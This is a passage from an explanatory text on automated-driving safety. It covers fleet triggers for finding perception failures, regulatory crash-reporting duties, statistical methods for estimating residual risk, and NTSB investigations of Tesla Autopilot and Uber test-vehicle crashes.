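Suppose the search returns 80 people carrying large objects. The detector missed 28 of them (35%) for at least a second, compared with 2% of other pedestrians. The engineer then runs paired tests like those with the dark and bright coats, and finds that the detector often misses people whose load hides their head and torso, whatever the load is made of. Tests of the whole car confirm that it fails to brake in time.

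"Pedestrian whose load hides the head and torso" fits the evidence better than other names for the condition. "Pedestrian with plywood" would leave out people carrying mattresses, and "partly hidden pedestrian" would include thousands of cases that the detector handles well.

The company can collect and label more clips of such pedestrians and retrain the detector. Until the new version is ready, it could exclude busy town streets from the ODD. It also puts 40 of the 80 clips into a *regression test*, which every later version of the software must pass, and keeps those clips out of the training data. The test also needs some clips of boards with nobody behind them, because otherwise a detector that reports a person behind every board would pass.

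### Signals that select recordings

Hard braking is only one possible signal. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) proposes that cars judge recordings by novelty, uncertainty or how critical the scenario is, because storing everything and filtering it later costs too much. Each signal has its own gaps:

| Signal | What it might find | What it tends to miss |
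|---|---|---|
| Driver takes over | Car drifting towards a barrier | Errors the driver doesn't notice |
| Hard braking | Late detection, braking for a road sign | An undetected person who stays on the pavement |
| Sensors disagree | Radar echo where the camera reports nothing | Objects that both miss |
| Models disagree | Two labels for one object | Errors both learned from the same data |
| Inconsistent track | Cyclist who vanishes and reappears | Objects never detected at all |
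| High uncertainty | Score close to the threshold | Confident errors |
| Unusual embedding | Vehicle with an odd shape | Errors on familiar-looking scenes |

Triggers also produce many false alarms. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and process ten frames per second, they process 3.6 billion frames a day. A trigger with one false alarm per 100,000 frames sends back 36,000 useless clips a day. If it also catches 40 real problems a day, only about one clip in 900 shows a real problem. Requiring two signals at once reduces the number of false alarms, but it also misses problems that produce only one signal.

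*A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) uses language models to write triggers in a specialised programming language. This could help a company quickly collect more examples of people with large loads from its fleet, but only after somebody has noticed the first one.

### Mining rare examples

Unusual embeddings can also help find objects that differ from others with the same label. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) points out that most research on rare data concerns rare classes, but detectors also make naive mistakes on unusual members of common classes, such as vehicles with irregular shapes.

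The method measures how rare an object is with a *flow model*, a neural network that reversibly converts the object's features x into numbers z that follow a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. Since the conversion is reversible, the model can calculate the density of the original features:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the bell curve. The second corrects for how much the conversion stretches or compresses the space around x. The lower the total, the rarer the object. The method then uses a cost-aware rule to select rare objects to add to the training data. Performance on rare objects improved by 30.97%, far more than overall performance did.

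This is good evidence that choosing examples by rarity helps a detector with rare objects. It doesn't show that the selected objects were dangerous, since a parade float in a car park may be as rare as one blocking a motorway. A rarity score, like a confidence score, exists only for objects that some detector has found, so the man behind the plywood may not get one.

### Shadow mode and hindsight

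In *shadow mode*, a second version of the software runs in the car without controlling it. The car saves a recording when this version would have acted differently from the active software or the human driver. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) cites work that predicts critical events as a first step towards testing adaptive cruise control in this way. A disagreement doesn't show which side was wrong, and the recording can't show how traffic would have reacted to the shadow version's choice.

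A larger model at the data centre can also process the whole recording, using later images to interpret earlier ones. Suppose the detector in the car first reports a pedestrian at 25 metres. The offline model recognises the same person in later, closer images and tracks the person back through the recording to a distance of 60 metres. The detector therefore reported the pedestrian 35 metres late, or about 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

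The car in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 23 metres to stop on a dry road, so it could still have stopped in time. On a wet road it needs 31 metres, and the same delay could cause a collision. Hindsight can therefore reveal a dangerous weakness even when no collision occurred. It works best for objects that the car approaches. A person who is visible only for a moment before a van hides them may never appear clearly enough in any frame. If the training labels for both models left out scooter riders, the offline model may also miss the riders that the detector missed.

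### The object that nothing detects

All the signals except the driver's reactions depend on a sensor or model detecting something. If they all miss a pedestrian and the driver has no reason to brake, the car records an empty street. ISO notes in its definition of a scene that only a simulation can contain a complete and objective scene, while a real car has an incomplete and possibly wrong picture of its surroundings.

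A drop in uploads triggered by sensor disagreement is poor evidence that few dangerous conditions remain. Suppose a fleet's cameras miss 1,000 pedestrians in a year. In 900 cases, the radar detects something and the disagreement triggers an upload. In the other 100, no sensor or model detects the person, who happens to stay out of the car's path. If engineers find and fix the causes of all 900, the uploads stop, but the cars still miss 100 pedestrians a year, for whom the radar provides no backup.

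Statistical weighting can't correct for events that have no chance of being uploaded. If a recording of a certain kind has a probability π of being uploaded, engineers can estimate how many such events happened by counting each upload 1/π times. For example, an uploaded event that had a 2% chance of upload counts as 50 events. Events with no chance of upload never appear in the data, so there are no recordings to weight.

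Uploading some recordings at random gives every event a chance of being included. People then have to label these recordings without seeing the software's boxes, which would draw their attention to what it found. This labelling is slow. If the silent misses happen once in 10,000 encounters, reviewers need to examine about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing one. They will also overlook a person who is invisible in the camera image.

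An independent reference sensor, such as a thermal camera, can help detect those people. But a thermal camera detects a warm pedestrian more easily than a cold mattress, and a company is likely to fit reference sensors to only a few cars. If 50 cars in a fleet of 100,000 have one, and the fleet encounters a condition 1,000 times a year, those 50 cars will encounter it about once every two years, assuming they drive like the rest. Test cars that mostly stay near the company's offices may never encounter it.

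Crash reports can reveal failures the car didn't detect, because an injured pedestrian or a witness can report the collision. This makes them the best check for blind spots shared by all the sensors, but they come only after harm has occurred and leave out conditions that haven't yet caused any. They can also miss the cause if, for example, the form has a field for darkness but none for a load the pedestrian was carrying.

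Drivers introduce a further bias. If many of them switch off an assistance function in heavy rain, the fleet returns little data from heavy rain with the function active. Few problems in that data could mean that the function copes well, or that the drivers who trust it least have stopped using it. (The next section covers estimates of how many conditions remain unseen.)

### Duties after release

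Under ISO 21448, this search is part of the manufacturer's work. By ISO's definitions, an insufficiency can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. Clause 13, on field monitoring, includes a process for evaluating and resolving SOTIF issues, and the plywood case would go through it. The 2022 edition is still current, but a company has to follow an ISO standard only if a law or contract requires it.

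The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles would create a legal duty in countries that apply them. The forum voted on the rules in June 2026, but that vote did not bring them into force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, draft UN Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months. If they don't, it takes effect around the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the vehicles covered as cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

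A co-chair of the working group said in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety argument and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and report on it after deployment, according to UN News. The version of the accompanying guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs includes templates for short-term and periodic reports and covers recording critical occurrences, but guidance on turning field data into new test scenarios was still being prepared. The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations.

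These reporting duties could spread knowledge of a condition beyond the company that found it. How much they help reveal silent misses depends on which occurrences must be reported. For example, a threshold based on the distance to the nearest detected pedestrian would not register a pedestrian the car never detected.

Some monitoring duties already apply. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has been in force since 22 September 2024 and has a section on monitoring these systems in operation. The European Union's rules on automated driving specify what in-use vehicle data manufacturers must report to the approval authorities (EUR-Lex).

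### Crash reporting in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. The order applies if a Level 2 or more automated system was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

A company must report a crash within five calendar days of learning about it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a *vulnerable road user*, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For systems at Level 3 and above, the same deadline applies if a vehicle is towed. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into monthly reports if property damage is expected to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage are also included if no other vehicle was involved or the automated car struck something.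 Level 2 systems have no monthly reports.

If the car had hit the man with the plywood while its assistance function was active, the order would have required the company to report it within five days. The company doesn't have to report anything because the driver braked in time. Similarly, when the car brakes on the false alarm for a road sign, the order requires no report if the van behind stops in time. If the van swerves into a barrier instead, the car can count as involved without being touched, since its braking contributed to the crash.

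NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the agency's plan to keep the order in its current form. Most of the 14 public comments expressly supported a three-year extension of the data collection, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to oversight. NHTSA published its response to the comments on 26 May 2026 while seeking approval for the extension from the White House budget office. The order sets a three-year reporting period from April 2025.

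The agency expects initial reports of about 3,704 Level 2 crashes and 5,425 crashes involving higher levels each year. These figures don't show which systems are safer, because the order doesn't require companies to report the total distance each fleet drives with the system active. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. A robotaxi operator that monitors its vehicles closely will hear of more minor collisions than a car maker that relies on customer complaints.

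Confidentiality also makes it harder for outside analysts to find triggering conditions. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automation system, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. A detail such as the plywood is most likely to appear in the written account, and without the version an analyst can't tell whether two crashes involved the same software.

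## Estimating the risk from conditions nobody has found

A company will release a car with some triggering conditions still undiscovered, however carefully it studies its test data and crash reports. To justify the release, it has to argue that the known and unknown conditions together pose an acceptable risk. The usual argument starts from the total failure rate, because a car on the road encounters both kinds.

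### From tolerable risk to a test

An acceptance criterion specifies how much risk is tolerable. ISO gives the example of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The validation target makes this criterion testable, for example by requiring no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of Y hours.

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues reconstruct the standard's worked example, an emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason. The system is allowed to do this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If vehicles in a country drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, the collision rate is one per 2 million kilometres. With a safety factor of 2, the system may brake needlessly at most once every 4 million kilometres.

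This is strict, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. The standard therefore allows the developer to convert the accepted rate of harm, A, into an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour, R:

R = A / (P(E) · P(C) · P(S))

P(E) is the probability that another vehicle is close behind when the car brakes. P(C) is the probability that its driver then can't avoid a collision, and P(S) is the probability that the collision is severe enough to count. If these are 10%, 5% and 100%, the limit becomes one needless braking per 20,000 kilometres. The assumed values of 10% and 5% make the test 200 times shorter, so they need as much evidence as the test itself.

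### The failure-free distance

Suppose a car fails with probability F in any given mile. The probability that it drives n miles without failing is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below F, the developer needs enough miles to make this probability no larger than 1 − C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

For small F, this is close to −ln(1 − C)/F. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the car has to drive about three times the average distance between failures at the limit.

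*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With F = 0.0000000109 and C = 0.95, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A test planned to allow for one death would require 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

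More frequent events are much easier to test. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, according to the same report, and a car could demonstrate that rate in about 1.6 million crash-free miles.

The 95% means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test only 5% of the time, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safer. The test also rejects many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car with half the human death rate would drive 275 million miles without a death only about 22% of the time.

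The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This lowers the human rate by about 8% and lengthens the test accordingly. It also fits the mathematics better, because deaths in the same crash are not independent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of billions of miles for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on a bell curve, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

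The assumptions matter more. Failures must occur independently and at a constant average rate, the car must stay the same, and the test driving must match later use in its mix of roads, weather and traffic. If customers do 1% of their driving in fog and the test cars do none, even a billion failure-free miles give no evidence about fog. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. A company that updates its software weekly would not be testing the same car throughout the 12.5 years.

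### Adding up the risk over conditions

A total also conceals where the risk comes from. If a developer can divide encounters into separate conditions, the expected harm is

risk = Σ (exposure × failure rate × severity)

Take a million encounters with pedestrians, including some like the man with the plywood from the previous section:

| Pedestrian | Encounters | Car fails to brake in time | Deaths per failure | Expected deaths |
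|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day, no large load | 900,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| At night, no large load | 99,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Load hides head and torso | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 0.500 |

The last row contains 0.1% of the encounters and 78% of the expected deaths. A developer who hasn't thought of large loads would add up the first two rows and get less than a quarter of the true risk. Random testing might not reveal the mistake. In 100,000 encounters, the car would meet about 100 pedestrians with large loads, and there is a 37% chance that it would brake in time for all of them.

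In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues propose a more detailed sum, which adds up the probability of harm over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event. The result is an upper bound because the sum counts an accident twice if it involves two conditions. But the bound holds only if all harm comes from these combinations, and a developer can't know whether it does.

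### The chance that the next event is new

The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses part of this problem. It uses the types of event seen exactly once to estimate the probability of meeting a type not seen at all. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula

P(new) = N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of events.

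If a company has collected 300 perception failures from its fleet and sorted them by triggering condition, and 12 of the conditions occur only once, the probability that the next failure has a new condition is about 12/300, or 4%. This is because 12 of the failures have a condition that doesn't occur among the other 299, so 4% of the failures would have been new to somebody who had seen all the others. The next failure should have about the same chance of being new.

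*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends this reasoning to conditions that a machine-learning system has met too rarely to support a claim about its reliability. If ten conditions in the example occur exactly twice, the general formula gives a probability of 2 × 10/300, or 6.7%, that the next failure is triggered by a condition seen once before. Counting conditions never seen before as well, the company would have at most one earlier example for nearly 11% of future failures.

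The estimate depends on how the engineers define a type. It rises if they list plywood, mattresses and cardboard separately, because more types then occur only once, and it falls to zero if they combine everything into "pedestrian missed".

The events must also be independent. If every car uploaded each failure twice, no condition would occur only once and the estimate would again be zero. *Forking* (2026) reports a milder underestimate in a test on text, with Good–Turing estimates between 86% and 94% of the measured share of new word sequences. It notes that natural text violates the independence assumption. Fleet data probably violate it too, since one snowstorm can produce dozens of similar failures.

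Even a correct estimate doesn't show how long the remaining search will take. If the missing 4% consists of ten conditions that each cause 0.4% of failures, another 300 failures would probably reveal about seven of them. If it consists of 40,000 conditions that each cause one failure in a million, a *heavy tail* of rare causes, the next 300 failures would reveal about 12, and fixing all 12 would leave the probability of a new condition at almost exactly 4%.

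The estimate also assumes that future failures will come from the same source as past ones. As Koopman points out, changes to the software or its surroundings can break this assumption. For example, failures recorded the year before electric scooters first appeared in cities included none involving scooters.

The estimate also gives only the probability that a failure has a new triggering condition, not the probability that it causes harm. If the fleet records one failure per 10,000 kilometres, a 4% estimate implies a new condition every 250,000 kilometres. That could mean an injury every 250 million kilometres if one in 1,000 of these failures injures somebody, or every 2.5 million if one in ten does. Counting types of condition can't show which rate is right, and the count omits failures that no sensor detected.

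### An error limit under a second condition

A developer may lack evidence even about conditions already on the list. Suppose a lidar detector meets its error limit at short range in dry weather. The developer might assume it also does so at long range or in rain. Patel and Jung (2026) tested this assumption in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*.

The car detector is an ensemble of four separately trained networks. It has two measures of uncertainty: how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differ, and how low their confidence is that the car exists. The system discards any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The error limit caps the average per-frame share of the remaining detections that are wrong.

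Before computing any results, Patel and Jung fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% for the error share. They added exploratory limits of 5% and 10% to see where the test could give a decisive result. They chose a threshold under one condition, applied it unchanged under another, and calculated a confidence interval for the error share under the second condition. The threshold passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

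The data came from nuScenes and KITTI, two public collections of recorded drives. The researchers compared near detections with far ones, clear weather with rain, and nuScenes with KITTI. They repeated everything with five random splits of the data.

When each frame was counted as a separate piece of evidence, 168 of 240 tests gave a pass or a fail. At the 1% limit, thresholds based on disagreement about position and size failed in all five divisions when moved from nuScenes to KITTI. The two datasets used separately trained detectors, so the detector changed as well as the scenes. One change from near to far distance caused failure in one division, and one from far to near caused failure in three. No threshold failed in rain at 1%. At the exploratory 10% limit, changes to far distance and to rain caused failures in at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the uncertainty measures.

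A common quality score would have missed some of these failures. It measures how well uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives one uncertainty measure for each change:

| Change | Wrong share of all detections | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% → 76% | 0.915 → 0.845 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
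| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

The separation score was slightly higher in rain, but the share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. More detections were wrong before any were rejected, and the wrong ones were spread differently over the frames. Rainy and clear scenes also differed in location and traffic, so the experiment doesn't prove that rain caused the increase.

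Thresholds that passed at 1% after a change of condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Because a system could pass by discarding every detection and so miss every car, Patel and Jung call for a second target that limits missed objects.

Frames from one recording are not independent, and neither are repeated boxes around the same pedestrian. In nuScenes, annotated frames are half a second apart and a scene lasts about 20 seconds, so a hedge that the detector mistakes for a car can appear in about 40 frames.

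When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence once, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive, all of them passes at the exploratory 10% limit. The data could not show that any threshold met or failed a target limit. The frame-by-frame failures are therefore warnings to follow up, and the sequence-level tests don't contradict them.

The shortage follows from the same formula as RAND's mileage. At a limit of 1%, choosing a threshold takes at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 299, sequences without an error. Testing it takes another 368, because the test allows half the error probability. The nuScenes subset used has 150 scenes, 24 of them in daytime rain, and the KITTI subset has 45 drives. At 20 seconds each, 667 sequences would take less than four hours to record. But they have to come from 667 independent situations, and even different nuScenes scenes can share a car, a day and the weather.

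### Whether residual risk can be a number

Putze and colleagues point out that the binding clauses of ISO 21448 on risk evaluation, analysis and test strategy allow a developer to assess every risk qualitatively. But the standard strongly promotes numerical acceptance criteria, and a developer who adopts a maximum rate of harm has to estimate the system's actual rate.

They favour quantification but find three flaws in the standard's worked example. Some of its probabilities leave out conditions they depend on. It covers one hazardous behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same injury. And it takes the other probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every system. In their own example, ice slides off a lorry onto the car behind. How often a car follows a lorry depends partly on the car itself, for instance on whether it tends to use motorways. Their more detailed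 calculation corrects these flaws in theory, but they leave how to obtain the probabilities to future work.

Koopman doubts that a correct overall rate would be enough to show that a car is acceptably safe. Human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that a company can choose a flattering baseline, such as an average that includes dangerous conditions its own cars avoid. The overall rate can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another, for example if a car halves deaths among its passengers but doubles them among wheelchair users. The standard partly addresses this objection by also requiring that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.

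Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the amount of test driving, including simulation, challenging routes and separate tests of redundant sensors. All had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. A draft technical specification they cite, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much test driving as current Level 2 systems. This amount is practical, but it isn't based on any calculation of the risk.

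A developer can measure how often a car brakes needlessly and can bound its crash rate before release, but test driving alone isn't enough to do the same for its death rate. None of the methods discussed here isolates the share of the risk that comes from undiscovered conditions, so the data in a safety case can't support a single figure for that share.

### When a developer may stop testing

The simplest defensible rule is to choose the software version, routes, distance and permitted number of failures before the test begins. If the car exceeds that number, the developer modifies the car and restarts the test from the beginning.

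Extending a failed test makes it easier to pass. Suppose a developer plans to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one death occurs. The developer continues to 435 million miles and accepts the car if there are no more deaths. Either distance would be a valid 95% test if chosen in advance. But the option to continue gives a car whose death rate is exactly at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and each further extension raises that chance.

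A *sequential test* allows continuous checking. After each failure, it compares how well two assumed failure rates explain the results, then accepts the car, rejects it or continues. Betschinske and colleagues show that both assumed rates must be at least as strict as the acceptance criterion. An earlier proposal for driver assistance broke this rule, so it could accept systems worse than the criterion more often than intended. The main advantage of a sequential test is that a failure doesn't force a restart. At 99% confidence, its shortest possible distance can be shorter than the fixed test's only if it has about a 92% or greater chance of rejecting a car that meets the stricter assumed rate.

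*Bayesian* methods combine the test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. The standard's distance formula comes from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright that used such a method with a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally plausible. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to low rates. It would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to about 176 million with no new test data. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge. Experience with an earlier car model is weak support for a more optimistic prior, since small software changes can alter a car's behaviour considerably.

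The developer also chooses the confidence level. The standard sets no minimum, and its example uses 67%. By the formula, 99% would require about 4.2 times the distance needed for 67%. Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which corresponds to a starting level of about 63%. A developer who chooses 67% should have to explain why it is acceptable for a car exactly at the limit to have a one-in-three chance of passing the test.

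Most of the evidence about deaths can come only after release. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year covers 275 million miles in a little over three months, if the software stays the same that long. The company can decide in advance to suspend the function if, for example, four deaths occur in the first 100 million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would reach that limit by chance about 2.5% of the time. But a fleet twice as deadly would reach it only 18% of the time, so the company also needs limits on more frequent warning signs, such as late detections and emergency braking.

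## What crash investigations show about triggering conditions

Counting deaths in its fleet can show a company how often its cars fail, but not why. For a few crashes, investigators have worked out the chain of causes from data the car recorded. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, establishes the causes of crashes without assigning legal blame. Five of its investigations, into crashes between May 2016 and March 2019, let us compare real failures with what an analysis of triggering conditions could have foreseen.

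Four of the cars were Teslas with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. The fifth was an Uber test vehicle that drove itself along mapped routes while an employee watched. All five ran software that is now more than seven years old, so the cases are better evidence about methods of analysis than about current cars. Four of the crashes predate ISO's 2019 specification.

### A trailer across the road

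On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a four-lane highway near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car drove under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the weather was clear, the road was dry, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

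The triggering condition was a trailer crossing from the side. Nothing in the car's data indicates that it identified the trailer as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The faulty output was therefore a missing obstacle, and the hazardous behaviour was maintaining speed. Tesla had designed the emergency brake for slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The brake would respond to an object that the software couldn't classify only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

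This was an insufficiency of specification, because the system wasn't designed to handle crossing traffic. It was probably also a performance insufficiency, since the NTSB judged that Level 2 technology of the time couldn't reliably recognise crossing vehicles. The investigation didn't establish why the sensors failed to identify this particular trailer. Investigators recovered images from the car, but these came from an unrelated event, so nobody could check what the camera had recorded.

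Regulators already knew about this type of crash. In a research project that began in 2007, NHTSA had identified eight types of collision between vehicles for testing automatic brakes, but it couldn't demonstrate and validate tests for two of them, straight crossing paths and left turns across a path. After the Williston crash, it tested a Tesla and a Mercedes in both situations on a track, and neither car responded effectively. None of the companies it contacted said they had designed the automatic brakes in their cars up to model year 2016 for such collisions.

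NHTSA closed its evaluation, which covered 43,781 Teslas, without finding a defect, as the emergency brake had not deviated from its design.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of a car driver who relied too much on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, during which the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings and sounded six chimes, but a light touch on the wheel was enough to stop the alerts each time. In ISO's terms, this is a multiple-point insufficiency, because the crash required both a perception system that missed the trailer and a monitoring system that counted an occasional touch as attention.

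Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to roads that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, where no lorry should cross, but the software allowed it on this highway at up to 90 mph. Enforcing the operational design domain in the manual would have excluded the triggering condition without any improvement in perception.

After the crash, Tesla shortened the time that drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, but it did not restrict Autopilot to the roads specified in the manual. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under another crossing trailer near Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver also died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* estimates the lorry's speed at 11 mph from the car's forward-facing video, so the camera had recorded the lorry well enough for people to measure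 its motion.

The crossing trailer was a known hazardous scenario by the time of the second crash, so better methods for discovering unknown conditions would not have helped that driver. The NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Tesla limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and in 2020 it rated the company's response unacceptable.

### A worn line and a concrete barrier

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X approached a left exit on a highway in Mountain View, California, where two diverging white lines enclose a triangle of unused road that ends at a concrete barrier. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds. The car steered left into the triangle 5.9 seconds before impact. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 62 mph towards the driver's chosen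 speed of 75 mph. It hit the barrier's crash cushion at 71 mph without warning the driver, who died.

The line between the car's lane and the triangle was worn, while the line on the far side of the triangle was clearer. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had briefly lost track of the lane or had followed the stronger line. The NTSB attributed the steering to limits of the vision software, a performance insufficiency, but could not determine the exact reason. The sun was also shining towards the camera, 6 degrees to the left and about 26 degrees above the horizon. Investigators who drove the route saw only minor glare but couldn't establish how the light had affected the camera.

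The barrier also exposed an insufficiency of specification. Tesla had designed the collision warning and emergency brake to recognise vehicles, not roadside equipment. The car was 114 metres from the crash cushion when it began to accelerate. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier stopping-distance example, a car needs about 78 metres to stop from 62 mph, so a system that recognised the cushion at that point could have stopped the car in time, even after the steering error.

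Several other factors contributed. The driver had a game open on his phone and was most likely distracted by it. Autopilot monitored his attention by the force of his hands on the wheel, which the NTSB considered ineffective. He would most likely have survived if the crash cushion had worked, but another car had wrecked it 11 days earlier. The highway patrol hadn't reported the damage, and the state's maintenance division was slow to repair such equipment.

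Before the crash, Tesla had warned drivers not to use automatic steering where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The car's records showed that Autopilot had steered left near the same spot on two earlier trips, and that the driver had corrected it within two seconds each time. Four days before his death, he wrote to a friend that the system had nearly taken him into the divider again. A company that uploads such steering corrections and groups them by location has good reason to review the recordings when two occur at the same divider.

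The same report summarises a less serious crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot was following another vehicle, which changed lanes to avoid a stationary fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph. Its warning system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 7 metres away. The emergency brake did not activate. The summary gives no reason for the late detection, which could have been due to a limit of the sensors or a rule for discarding stationary echoes.

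### A pedestrian whom the software kept reclassifying

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows most clearly how a perception error can depend on later software to become dangerous. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The test vehicle approached at about 44 mph and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the software interpreted her:

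| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
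| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The perception system first detected her about 107 metres away, and a car with the brakes from the stopping-distance example needs about 43 metres to stop from that speed. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. A test that only checked whether the system had detected an object would have recorded a success.

The next failure was in prediction. The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified an object, it ignored the earlier positions. It therefore treated the pedestrian as standing still after each change, and then as moving along the road once it had kept one class for a moment. It didn't predict that she would walk into the car's lane until she was nearly there.

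Uber's software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. That omission alone might not have been fatal, because the software could still use a pedestrian's observed movement to predict that they would cross, if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. Its classification of the victim was unstable, but remembering her earlier positions might have compensated for that.

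At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planning software planned a path around her. At 1.2 seconds, it detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second so that a false alarm wouldn't cause a violent manoeuvre. After that second, the permitted braking of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not allowed the system to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a collision. The system sounded an alert and began to slow gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

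By a rough calculation, if the car had reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph. Braking at that point would have made much difference only if both the delay and the limit had been removed.

The operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.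 Uber had reduced the crew from two to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the videos of its operators. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency brake because their radar might have interfered with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact.

The investigators did not explain why the classification was unstable. Darkness is a weak explanation for errors in lidar data, although it was night, the woman wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. The bicycle may have given her an outline that matched no class well. To isolate the triggering condition, a tester would have had to run the same software on the same scene without the bicycle, then with the bicycle in daylight.

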